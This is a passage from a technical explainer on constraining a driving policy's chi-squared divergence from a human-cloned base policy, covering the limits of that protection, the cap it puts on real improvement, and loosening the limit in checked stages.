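In practice the protection is less complete than the inequality suggests, because the base policy is normally a clone that gives every action some small probability, and the penalty relies on estimates from a limited number of runs. A limit also preserves the base policy's flaws. If everyone follows the car in front too closely, a policy that must stay near their behaviour will do much the same.

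A limit on $\chi^2$ also restricts real improvement, because the inequality still holds when $g$ is the true reward. A policy with a $\chi^2$ of at most 0.25 can't beat people's average reward by more than half a standard deviation, however good its objective is. Always taking the best of five equally common routes requires a $\chi^2$ of 4, which allows a gain of up to two standard deviations, reached if the other four routes are equally bad. With a limit of 0.25, the policy would still have to use the worse routes for 60% of its trips. No finite limit allows a route that nobody has ever taken, even if it is safe and shorter than all five.

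An engineer can loosen the limit in stages, checking crashes, near misses and people's opinions before each step. This slows the improvement, and a step can still be unsafe if the checks before it missed a problem.
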